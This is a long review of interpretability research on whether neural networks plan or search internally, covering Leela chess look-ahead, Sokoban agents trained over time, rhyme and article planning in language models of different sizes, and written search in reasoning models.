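The look-ahead seemed to be working in these positions. Patching the third move's landing square still had an unusually large effect, and a probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Setting the key weight in head 12 to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of cases, about as often as in solved puzzles. In one mate-in-two puzzle, this change cut the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The look-ahead made the correct move more likely, but not enough for the network to choose it.

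Sandmann and colleagues think a learned preference for safe play outweighed it. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of them the network chose a quiet move instead. Late layers also shifted probability towards moves that protect the player's king and reduce the opponent's threats.

To test this explanation, researchers found the direction in Leela's activations that most increases its preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and pushed layer 13 the opposite way. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 92.4%, up from 88.6%, and random pushes helped much less. But the same push also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, so it does more than recover answers the network had already found. Puzzles reward sacrifices, and a network that gives less weight to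 the opponent's threats will find more of them whether or not it has looked ahead. The evidence that Leela finds these solutions by looking ahead therefore comes mainly from the patching and probe results.

A flawed training goal does not appear to explain the failures. Leela learns to match the results of a search, not to solve puzzles, but when the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. Training on these positions would therefore have taught the network to play the solution. In 97% of cases, Leela's estimate of its winning chances was also higher after the correct move than after the move it chose, so even a one-ply external search using that estimate would have corrected most of the errors.

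In thousands of these positions, the winning line can be found inside Leela, but the network plays a different move.

### The missing comparison

All of these measurements come from strong Leela networks. Jenner's, Cruz's and Sandmann's teams tested the same network, and Lin and colleagues tested a larger one. Researchers used Little Demon 2 only to help select puzzles and altered boards, and nobody reported whether it looks ahead. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks of different widths, depths and training generations, but they tested only one network for look-ahead.

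No study appears to have measured look-ahead across chess networks of different strengths, or in one network at several stages of training. Such a comparison would settle whether stronger chess networks show less look-ahead. The networks needed for it are available, since Ruoss and colleagues have released the weights of theirs and the Leela project has published many of its own.

In the tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, adding a tree search of 400 simulations per move raised the rating of AlphaZero's policy network by 693 points, from 1777 to 2470. Leela's network, which is stronger, gained 566 points. It may have gained less from external search because it already looks ahead internally or because it has less need to look ahead at all.

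*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. Its experiment uses Maia-3, a network that Monroe and colleagues trained to predict human players' moves. Maia-3 takes the players' ratings as an input, so a researcher can make it imitate a weak or a strong player without changing its weights.

Litman raised this setting from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100. He studied forks, which are moves that attack two pieces at once, in this case the king and queen. At each setting, he switched off the network's 128 attention heads one at a time and recorded how much the fork's score changed. He calculated the average layer of the heads, giving more weight to those with larger effects. Between the lowest and highest settings, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper into the eight-layer network for knight forks and 0.52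 to 0.55 layers deeper for forks by other pieces. The average moved deeper at every step for every piece.

He compares this shift to deeper layers with van Opheusden and colleagues' finding that people plan further ahead as they gain expertise. But deeper layers don't correspond to later moves in the game. If the shift reflected longer look-ahead, it should be larger for a mate in three than for a mate in one. After subtracting the shift for the best alternative move in the same position, Litman found a remaining shift of 0.12 layers for mates in three and 0.15 for mates in one, with overlapping margins of error. Even blunders shifted 0.2 to 0.3 layers deeper.

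The rating input sets the strength of the player whose moves Maia-3 predicts, not the network's own competence. At a setting of 700, the network may analyze the position just as well as at 2500 but give the fork a lower score because weak players often miss it.

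## Sokoban agents examined over the course of training

A rough version of the comparison missing for chess networks exists for a network that plays Sokoban. Researchers recorded how much the network gained from extra thinking time on the same set of levels throughout its training.

In the version of Sokoban these studies use, the player moves one square at a time around an 8-by-8 area and has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player has to stand behind a box to push it, so a box in a corner is stuck because there are walls behind it. Unless the corner is a target, the level is lost.

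Other mistakes are harder to foresee. In one level that Taufeeque and colleagues describe, the network first moved box C one square to the right. When it then tried to push box A to a target, it blocked box B's only path. Pushing A first would have left room for all the boxes. A player who considers one box at a time notices the problem only after the level has become unsolvable.

### An agent with no planner built in

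In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether a fairly ordinary network could learn to solve such puzzles by trial and error. Earlier researchers had usually given their systems either a model of the game and a planning algorithm, or a network whose structure copied such an algorithm. Guez and colleagues gave neither to their agent, a system that learns by acting and receiving rewards. Its network has three layers, runs them three times before each move, and carries its internal state over to the next move.

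After a billion training steps, the agent with memory solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. A large network without memory solved 96%, and an agent with built-in simulations of the game solved 84%.

Guez and colleagues reasoned that a system that plans should do better with more time. They held the trained agent still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. This raised the share of medium-difficulty levels it solved by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network did not improve.

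The medium levels are newly generated ones that a smaller network failed ten times in a row, with its memory erased at every step. A second round of filtering, with a stronger network, produced the hard levels. Quick judgment therefore tends to fail on these levels, much as it does on the chess puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected. The agent already solves nearly all ordinary levels, so extra time can't help it much there.

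A tree search program guided by a small network still did better than the agent on the hardest levels, but it took much longer. It solved 94% of them in ten hours of computing, while a nine-layer version of the agent solved 80% in under 48 minutes.

### What the agent does with extra time

Taufeeque and colleagues trained the same kind of agent for two billion steps. It has 1.29 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as Leela. Their main result on thinking time is a 4.7% gain from six extra thinking steps, which matches the earlier result. The gain stops growing beyond six steps and is slightly smaller by sixteen.

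*Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) examines the levels that the agent solves with six thinking steps but fails without them. With the extra time, the first three boxes reach their targets later and the fourth reaches its target sooner. Without it, the agent fails because it pushes the nearest boxes onto their targets too quickly. Part of the benefit may be trivial, since an agent can't make a bad move while standing still. But even without thinking steps, the first box takes more than six steps on average to reach its target, so in many levels the agent must be using the extra time to find a better solution.

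On some levels the agent also gives itself extra time by pacing, which means walking in a loop back to where it started without touching a box. Each step carries a 0.1-point penalty, and training discounts later rewards by 3% per step, so an agent that paces for four steps loses 0.4 points and reduces the value of everything it earns afterwards by about 11%. If pacing were useless, two billion steps of training should have removed it, as they did in a comparison network without memory, which almost never paces.

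Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these loops on medium levels. Most began within the first five moves, when a mistake can do the most damage. In a further test, whenever the agent was about to start a loop, they held it still for the same number of steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same path it had taken after the loop for at least 30 steps.

New versions of the agent were also trained with the option to stand still, for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller that penalty was, the more often these agents stood still, while the total number of steps they spent on loops and pauses stayed about the same. This is hard to explain unless most loops are a way to gain time, though a few are probably accidents.

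### Reading the plan and changing it

To find out what happens during a pause, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe that predicts, for each square, whether a box will later leave it and in which direction. The probe predicts more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happen. The median solution to an ordinary level is 30 steps long, so the agent's internal activity often contains the routes of its boxes for the whole level.

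Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, developed these probes and used them to watch plans form. Routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, until they meet. In one example, the probe first shows a box taking the obvious route, which is blocked, and within a few steps shows a longer one. Bush and colleagues also held the agent still for five steps, which gave it fifteen extra passes through its layers, and the plans matched its later moves better as the passes went on. A probe given only the board did far worse, so the routes come from the agent's computation and not from the probe.

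Both groups then edited the plans. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the agent's activity so that it encoded the long one. In the final layer, this made the agent push the box the long way round 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random changes of the same size. Taufeeque and colleagues made smaller edits in standard levels. Using the probe for box moves, they could get the agent to make a different move of their choice in 82.5% of cases, compared with only 20.7% using a probe for the agent's own movements. The agent seems to plan where the boxes will go and work out its own steps from that.

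A plan forced on the agent doesn't always last. In a nearly empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the agent's activity for four steps, which made it follow an inefficient plan. When they stopped, it computed a shorter route and took it.

### Does the agent compare plans?

All this shows that the agent has a plan, but not that it searches. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for two plans present at the same time, or for a value attached to each, and found neither. In one level, the probe first showed a route taking a box down and then right, but the agent later settled on another route. The agent could have been comparing two plans or correcting a single one.

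The researchers could read the agent's overall estimate of its future reward almost perfectly, but when they read it square by square, they found no separate values for different routes. The estimate probably just reflects how many squares the agent still has to cross. In an earlier version of the paper, they wrote that the probes gave very little evidence of search, although they thought the agent's behavior strongly suggested it. The probes may have missed search because of their training. They learned to predict the moves the agent went on to make, so they had no examples of routes it considered and rejected.

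In their later study of the weights, Taufeeque and colleagues did without probes. The agent's internal state consists of 96 channels, each of which is a map with one number for every square. They found that 59 of these hold routes. One channel, for example, has high values on squares from which a box will move right. Erasing the stored contents of these 59 channels lowered the success rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. The agent builds its routes as follows:

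1. The first layers mark squares next to the boxes and the targets as possible starts and ends of a route.
2. Each pass extends the routes by about one square per layer. The connections that continue a route in a straight line are stronger than those that turn it.
3. Walls produce negative values. These travel back along any route that runs into the wall and erase it, which frees the agent to try another direction.
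4. Where a box could leave a square in two directions, each route suppresses the other until only the stronger is left.

The researchers tested the last two steps by interfering with them. In a level with two equally good routes, they removed the connections through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, and both routes stayed active. In another level, they made the negative values at a wall positive, and the agent planned a route through the wall.

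This comes much closer to search than the probes had suggested, although the agent evaluates routes crudely. It chooses whichever route first connects a box to a target, which is usually the shorter one. Taufeeque and colleagues got it to choose a route of 13 squares over one of 7 by starting it with two half-drawn routes. Slides on this work, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, describe what the agent uses to judge routes as "sort of a value function". The agent does search by the group's own definition, so the probes had probably given a false negative.

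### How the gain from thinking changes during training

The same agent provides the closest thing to a direct test of whether networks search less as they improve. Taufeeque and colleagues saved copies of it throughout training and tested each copy on the same medium and hard levels, once with no extra time and once with eight thinking steps at the start. The difference between the two success rates is how much the agent gains from thinking longer at that stage of training.

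Most of the gain appears within the first 70 million training steps, and it grows a little more until about 200 million, a tenth of the way through training. After that, it stays about the same on hard levels and slowly declines on medium ones. An earlier version of *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024) described the gain on hard levels as still increasing, so how flat that trend is remains a matter of judgment. The decline on easier levels appears in every version, starting with the abstract.

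Meanwhile, the agent kept improving. The table shows the share of levels it solved at four points in training, alongside results for the network without memory.

| Training steps | Agent, ordinary levels | Agent, medium levels | Network without memory, medium levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4% | 47.9% | 18.6% |
| 500 million | 97.9% | 66.6% | 39.7% |
| 1 billion | 99.2% | 70.4% | 50.0% |
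| 2 billion | 99.3% | 76.6% | 59.4% |

This design avoids several problems of the chess studies. It follows one learner, as Charness did with his Canadian player, but uses tens of thousands of test levels instead of a handful of positions. The levels don't change, so the result can't come from filtering them again at each stage. The researchers also measured competence and the gain from thinking on the same copies of the network.

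The gain from extra time rose with competence for the first 200 million training steps, during which the agent learned to solve more than nine in ten ordinary levels. If competence made search unnecessary, the gain should have been largest in a weak agent and shrunk as the agent improved. An untrained agent gains nothing from extra time because it has not yet learned to use it. The later decline on medium levels does fit the argument that competence replaces search, since the agent kept improving at those levels while extra time helped it less. On hard levels, extra time still helped after another 1.8 billion steps of training.

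On the Sokoban evidence, search would appear to fade with competence if agents were tested only on medium levels late in training, but not if they were tested on hard levels. Human chess players show a similar split between easy and hard positions.

### What a shrinking gain could mean

The gain from extra time measures how much better the agent does with more time than it takes by default, not how much it searches. The gain can shrink for several reasons.

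Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the agent learns better heuristics for when to think. On their account, early in training it tends to push the nearest box straight to a target. Later it may recognize the medium levels where this is a mistake and take its time there, by pacing or by starting with a harmless move. Extra steps at the start would then help less, because the agent would take that time anyway. If this is right, the agent has become more selective about when to deliberate, like the stronger players on Lichess, rather than deliberating less. Counting loops on the same medium levels at each stage of training would test this, since the agent should pace more, or at better moments, as the gain from extra steps declines.

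The agent may also have become faster at planning. If its nine layers per move can now complete a route that used to take three moves' worth of computation, extra time will add little even though the search is the same. The network without memory is an extreme case, because it recomputes everything at each move and so by design gains nothing from extra time. Yet a probe can read its box moves 50 steps ahead with 80% accuracy.

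Some of the decline could also come from the agent having fewer failures left to fix. It failed 52.1% of medium levels after 100 million steps and 23.4% at the end. The final gain of 4.7 percentage points means that six thinking steps fix about a fifth of the remaining failures. If they had also fixed a fifth at 100 million steps, the gain would have been about 10 points then and would have halved since, with thinking still just as useful on levels the agent would otherwise fail. If the gain fell by less than that, thinking would be fixing a growing share of failures. The levels still unsolved late in training are also harder, so the two shares are not strictly comparable.

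Finally, the agent may really have replaced some of its planning with learned patterns, as in the chess argument. Unlike Leela, it has an incentive to do so, because it is penalized for every step it spends pacing.

The weights provide some evidence against wholesale replacement. In saved copies of the network, Taufeeque and colleagues measured the connections through which rival routes suppress each other. These were absent for the first 10 million steps, had taken their final form by 19 million, and kept getting stronger until the end of training. So the network's mechanism for choosing between routes was getting stronger while its gain on medium levels was falling. Stronger suppression might also settle the choice sooner, which would fit the idea that the agent plans faster. But the weights show only what the network can do, not how often the choice between routes matters on a medium level.

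Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their own agent every million training steps for the first 50 million. They measured how well probes could read its plans and how many more medium levels it solved when given five thinking steps. Both measures rose together, and the agent began to benefit from time to think at about the point when it began to form readable plans. They stopped measuring before the gain on medium levels starts to fall. Continuing to two billion training steps would show whether the plans for those levels become complete sooner, stay the same or fade.

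### An agent that plans in the open

The agent in *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) learns a separate model of Sokoban, which predicts what the board will look like after a move. Before each real move, the agent makes 19 imaginary ones in this model, deciding which moves to try and when to return to the current position and start another line. The agent learned its search method itself, and the method differs from the standard ones. For example, the agent abandons a line as soon as it makes an irreversible mistake.

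The agent's imaginary moves are search in the strict sense. All of this search is visible, because the moves take place outside the agent's own network and the model produces an image of every position it predicts. In one example, a reader can follow four imagined lines of play in which the agent pushes different boxes, see the predicted reward of each, and watch the agent carry out the third.

After 50 million steps, the agent solved about 95% of ordinary levels, compared with 56.7% for the same learning algorithm without the model. Chung and colleagues then gave the trained agent fewer imaginary moves than it had during training, and it solved fewer levels. They report that planning still improved its performance significantly "even at the end of training".

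This result is compatible with the declining gain in the recurrent agent. Thinker's training ended at 50 million steps, a point at which the recurrent agent's gain was also still rising, so Thinker's result doesn't show what happens later. Thinker's agent also had 19 imaginary moves before every real one throughout its training. An agent that has learned to rely on them will do badly without them, even if a differently trained agent could manage. And because the number of imaginary moves is fixed, it can't fall as the agent improves, and it is the same before an obvious push as before a difficult one.

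### How far one small network goes

Some of these findings appear in more than one training run. Guez and colleagues found the gain from extra time in five networks, and Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and connections in four more agents they trained from different random starting points. A smaller agent, with one layer that runs once per move, also paces and gains from extra time. It plays worse than the main agent and its plans are less accurate over long distances, so the stronger of the two agents looks further ahead.

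The agent's planning method also carries over to levels larger than those it trained on, which would not happen if it had only memorized solutions to small ones. After Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the agent's output stage with one that accepts boards of any size, it solved some levels three to four times as large, including one that it could solve only after 128 thinking steps. It failed on the largest boards because its routes faded before they reached a target. When the researchers made the connections that maintain and extend the routes 20% stronger, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level. When they made them 40% stronger, its plan for such a level got stuck in a loop.

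But all these recurrent agents share a design that suits the game unusually well. Boxes move one square at a time, and each layer passes information from a square to its neighbors, so a network can draw a route by extending it from square to square. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that other types of network, or networks trained on other games, may learn something quite different. They also can't yet explain how even the agent they studied decides to leave one box half-way and work on another.

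The agent is therefore good evidence that a network can come to rely more on thinking time as it gets better, and can keep relying on it for hard problems long after it has mastered the easy ones. We can't tell from this agent how often that happens in other networks. The decline on medium levels is no easier to generalize, because the agent has so little room to store patterns.

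## Advance planning in language models of different sizes

Language models can store far more patterns than the Sokoban agent. Developers often release the same design in several sizes, measured by the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Researchers can therefore give the same test to weaker and stronger models, which nobody seems to have done for look-ahead in chess networks.

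A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but English often requires it to prepare for what comes later. For example, "an accountant" is the natural way to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". "An" is right only because of the word after it, so a model that reliably writes "an" here must already have some information about "accountant".

A rhyming couplet poses the same problem over a longer distance. The last word of the second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first, and the words before it should lead to it naturally.

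The model can store this information in its activations. It computes these for every token it reads or writes, and its attention heads make them available at later tokens, so activations at the end of a couplet's first line can influence every word of the second. But a model could also start the second line without having selected its last word, and use the first line to find a rhyme only when it reaches that word. Both methods can produce the same line, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which one it used.

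### A rabbit before the line begins

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, choosing "rabbit" only when it reached the end of the line, because the word rhymes with "grab it" and fits the carrot.

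The researchers trained a second network to translate the model's activity into features, each of which ideally stands for one concept, such as a word or a rhyme sound. They then traced which features had led the model to write "rabbit". Several important ones were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which both rhyme with it.

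When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model tended to end the line with "habit", and the words leading up to the ending changed too. The line now called the man's hunger "a powerful habit" instead of comparing it to an animal's. The "rabbit" features had helped to produce the word "like" by activating features that promote comparisons. In another test, the researchers suppressed the features for both words and added a feature for "green" from a different poem. This changed the ending only when they did it at the line break.

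Haiku's activity at the line break therefore meets the definition of a plan representation, a test that Leela's look-ahead has not yet passed.

It is less clear how often Haiku plans. The researchers added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. This shows that Haiku can write towards a word someone else has added, but not how often it chooses one in advance by itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tool missed the planned words in the other poems, or the model sometimes improvises. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they publish are the successful ones.

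### "An accountant" in five sizes

Hanna and Ameisen turned the idea into a test that they could repeat on models of different sizes. In Hanna and Ameisen (2026), *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a model engages in latent planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write that word or concept later on.
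- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write a context that suits it.

A model may plan forward without planning backward. For example, a model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But it would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

The phrase "an accountant" can meet both conditions. Hanna and Ameisen gave five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which call for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they scored the two articles separately. All five models did well on "a". The two smallest never wrote "an", the middle two sometimes did, and only the largest wrote it in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

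A small model might fail because it doesn't know the word "accountant", so Hanna and Ameisen also used simple subtraction. The model reads that two cats are there and one goes away, then has to continue "Now, there" with "is" or "are" and the number. Every model gave the correct number when given the correct verb, and the small models did so even when given the wrong one, writing things like "there are 1 dog". The small models could work out the answer, but they did not use it one word earlier to choose the verb.

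The researchers then looked for features that represented the planned word and were active before the article. When they set these features to zero in examples a model had got right, the model became less likely to write "an". When they multiplied the features by five in examples it had got wrong, "an" became much more likely. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. The intervention also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which have the beginnings of the same mechanism. These models had far fewer planning features active when they wrongly wrote "a" than when they correctly wrote "an".

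Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the feature for "accountant" raises the probability of "an" directly, because the two words often appear together. When they changed the planning features while holding all the model's other features fixed, most of the effect disappeared, so the planning features must work largely through other features, such as ones that promote "an".

None of these changes had much effect where the correct article was "a". The models had about as many planning features active in those examples as in the others, but they write "a" by default, so they did not need the features. Testing only words that take "a" would have shown no sign, at any model size, that the features mattered.

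The pattern holds less well in Spanish. When the task used "el" and "la", even the best model wrote "la" in fewer than 60% of the cases that needed it, and the researchers found few planning features. They suspect that Qwen-3 is weak in languages other than English and Chinese.

### Couplets show less planning than single phrases

Hanna and Ameisen also had the Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets. The largest of the five rhymed about 60% of the time, but mostly without planning the line. It wrote the first half of the second line with little regard for the ending. Near the end, features that track how close the line break is directed the model's attention back to the first line, where it found the rhyme sound.

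To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to 40% of cases, which is forward planning. If the models were also planning backward, they should have chosen earlier words that made the new rhyme easier to reach. The researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the altered one, and had the model finish each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model reached the new rhyme about equally often from both, so the altered line's wording had not made it easier to reach.

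The larger models did show shorter-range planning in some couplets. A feature for "night", for example, became active just before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen strengthened features like this while the models continued children's stories. In one sentence, a girl who had seen a cat and started to follow it instead saw a cat "in the night". Larger models produced the feature's word more often, and more often adapted the words before it. Even in the largest model, only about 10% of outputs contained the word, made sense and had a suitably adapted context. The researchers judged the adaptation by hand and say they are rather uncertain about this result.

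They suggest that planning appears late because it is hard to learn. A model has to learn both to represent a later word and to prepare for it, and the preparation differs from task to task. Ordinary training may also do little to encourage planning. When a model learns to predict existing text, it sees the correct "an" before predicting "accountant" even if it would have written "a", so the mistake doesn't affect its later predictions. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own output, mistakes included, which may put more pressure on it to plan.

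### Information at the line break that most models ignore

A probe can often predict what a model will write, and some researchers have taken this as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could also predict many of the words a model will write when it counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though counting requires no planning.

They repeated one such experiment, in which a model reads the first sentence of a story and must write a second that introduces an animal. For some models, a probe could predict the animal fairly well from the last token of the prompt. They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the model had been relying on the information there, the animal should have changed to match. This happened in fewer than 10% of cases for every model, and the original animal usually still appeared.

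*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) reports the same gap in couplets and across more model sizes. Ma and Rui tested Qwen3, Google's Gemma-3 and Meta's Llama-3. They trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at either the line break or the first word of the second line, then compared the probes' accuracy. If the model gathers information about the rhyme at the line break in particular, probes should be more accurate there.

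In Gemma-3, this gap in accuracy rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In the other two families, the gap was clearly above zero in the largest models, but not in those with up to 8 billion parameters. On ordinary prose, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the couplet result does not reflect a general ability to read future text.

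To find out whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui used activation patching between pairs of prompts whose first lines differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They counted how often the second line switched to the other prompt's rhyme. In one example, a line that should have rhymed with "fright" ended in "appear". The table shows results for some of the models when Ma and Rui replaced one token's activations in every layer.

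| Model | Parameters | Other rhyme after replacement at the last word | Other rhyme after replacement at the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 | 1 billion | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 | 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 | 27 billion | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 | 1 billion | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 | 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

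The high figures for the last word do not show planning. Replacing the activations for "fright" with those for "fear" is almost the same as changing the word, and a model that improvises also has to use that word to find a rhyme.

The line break is more informative, and only the largest Gemma-3 used it. Replacing the activations there in a single layer changed the rhyme in up to 63% of samples. This estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%, because it comes from only five pairs of prompts. No other model showed an effect close to this size. Up to about layer 30, the largest model's rhyme depended on the activations at the last word, and after that on those at the line break. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads, which reproduced 90% of the effect on their own. In the Gemma-3 with 12 billion parameters, information about the rhyme could be read from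 the activations at the line break, but replacing that information did not change the rhyme in any of 100 attempts.

Replacing activations at the line break tests one possible location for a plan. If the replacement has no effect, the model may still prepare for the rhyme using activations at the last word of the first line.

### How small a model can plan

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters for advance planning. They averaged a model's activations over 85 first lines ending in one rhyme sound, did the same for another sound, and added one and a half times the difference between the averages to the activations at a single token. In one couplet, this steered a model from the sound of "wing" to that of "light". The second line changed from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden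 light". The two lines differ from the third word, well before the rhyme.

They also tested whether the second line prepared for its rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete the second line. For example, a model that had written "And stood for years, enduring every trick" after a line ending in "brick" would be given only "And stood for years, enduring every". If the line had prepared for its rhyme, the model should often restore a word with the same sound, even without the first line. All 23 models did so more often than chance. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones, and models with extra training in following instructions did better than those without. In a separate test, steering the models at the end of a question towards an answer such as "heart" instead of "eye" also shifted them from "an" towards "a".

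Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal, beginning at 1 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen's couplet results are much weaker. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) found no planning in Gemma-2-2B's completion of the carrot couplet. The model ended its line with "a crunchy habit", and features for "habit" affected the output only when that word was due.

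Some of the disagreement arises because the studies count different things as planning. Nainani and colleagues require a feature for one particular later word, and suppressing that feature must change the next token, change a word in between and remove the later word. A model that leaned towards the sound "-ight" without settling on a word would fail that test but could pass Maar and colleagues' test. Some of the preparation that Maar and colleagues measured may also come from meaning. Lines that end in "light" or "night" tend to be about similar things, so steering towards the sound may also steer towards the topic. A line about darkness is more likely to end in "night" whether or not the model planned the rhyme.

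Small models do sometimes plan for specific tokens in other tasks. Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B switched between planning and improvisation when writing short programs. One program had to sort pairs by their second element. The model wrote a comma after the name of the list because it was going to specify that element with a "1" a few tokens later. When the researchers suppressed the feature for "1", the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

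At the line break, however, small models seem to have no usable plan for the rhyme. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the Haiku result on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Strengthening a feature for "around" at the line break made Gemma 2 2B begin its next line with "around" in 703 of 720 attempts, but did not change the rhyme. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which keeps the poem's original rhyme. Jacopin then replaced all the model's activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two poems' activations did differ, so the line break held some information about the rhyme word, but the model did not use it to rhyme.

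Size alone doesn't determine which models use the line break. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect at the line break in only two of their model types, Gemma3 27B and the older Gemma2 9B. Ma and Rui found none in Llama-3 70B, which is nearly eight times the size of Gemma2 9B. Something else about the Gemma models' design or training must also matter, but neither group knows what.

### The same couplet in a stronger model

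The open models in these studies are far from the strongest available. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic returned to the carrot couplet with the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the more of the original's information the description must have captured.

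The descriptions at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They rebuilt one activation from the original descriptions and another from the edited ones, then added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, and one line ended in "a ferocious mouse".

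So a much stronger model than Haiku also represents a rhyme in advance and uses it. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as a mouse "in a house of a cat". The descriptions can contain invented details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on themes that recur in them. The steering result is better evidence than the descriptions. The example had been public since March 2025, so Opus 4.6 may have been trained on it. Because the two Anthropic studies used different interventions, their success rates of 70% and about half do not show that planning declined from Haiku to Opus.

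### Why this does not refute the argument from expertise

Within the model families that researchers have compared, detectable planning mostly increases with size. This need not contradict the argument from chess, which predicts less detectable planning with greater expertise, because a larger model is not a more practiced one. Its extra capacity could make room for planning even if practice tends to replace it.

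Comparing a model before and after instruction training holds size fixed, so it is closer to studying the effect of practice than comparing models of different sizes. Maar and colleagues found more planning after instruction training. Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B already planned before it, but less effectively. Hanna and Ameisen found that it made Qwen-3 models much better at choosing "is" but slightly worse at choosing "an". None of these studies followed a model throughout its training, as Taufeeque and colleagues did with their Sokoban agent.

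That agent's gain from extra thinking rose before it declined on medium levels, and the language models may all still be in the rising part. A model has to learn to prepare for "accountant" before it can stop needing to, and of the Qwen-3 models that Hanna and Ameisen examined internally, only the largest reliably writes "an". A stronger model might store "an accountant" as a single phrase, much as a chess master may store a sequence of moves as one chunk. Hanna and Ameisen considered whether their models already do this, and argued that it is much less plausible for a phrase like "is 1 dog left". They did not test whether it happens in models that find the task trivial.

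The tasks are also very small. A model only has to prepare for one word, usually one to eight tokens ahead, while current models can work on a software project for the equivalent of a day. Planning such a project may use different mechanisms, and much of it may take place in written reasoning.

Finally, none of these experiments shows a model comparing alternatives. Haiku comes closest, because "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break and "habit" took over when the researchers suppressed "rabbit". This is evidence that Haiku had two candidates, but not that it worked out what line each would lead to and chose the better one. The rhyme sound may have activated both words, one more strongly than the other. Researchers could test this by making a good line ending in "rabbit" harder to write, without weakening the word itself, and checking whether the model switches to "habit"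 before it begins the line.

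## Search written out as text by reasoning models

Language models do much of their work on longer problems in writing. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write out its thinking, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Everything it writes becomes input for the next word, so it can build on an earlier result or drop one approach and try another. Part of its search is therefore visible in the text.

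*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) includes a solution in which the model writes out its search. The problem is to find the whole number *n* for which the minimum of a certain sum of square roots is also a whole number. The model first describes the square roots as pieces of a path across a grid and suggests replacing the path with one straight line. It then expresses doubt that this is allowed and switches to calculus, which gives √(*n*⁴ + 289). It writes that this seems too simple, rechecks its steps, and then factors 289. The factors 17 and 17 would make *n* zero, so it rejects them and uses 1 and 289, which give *n* = 12.

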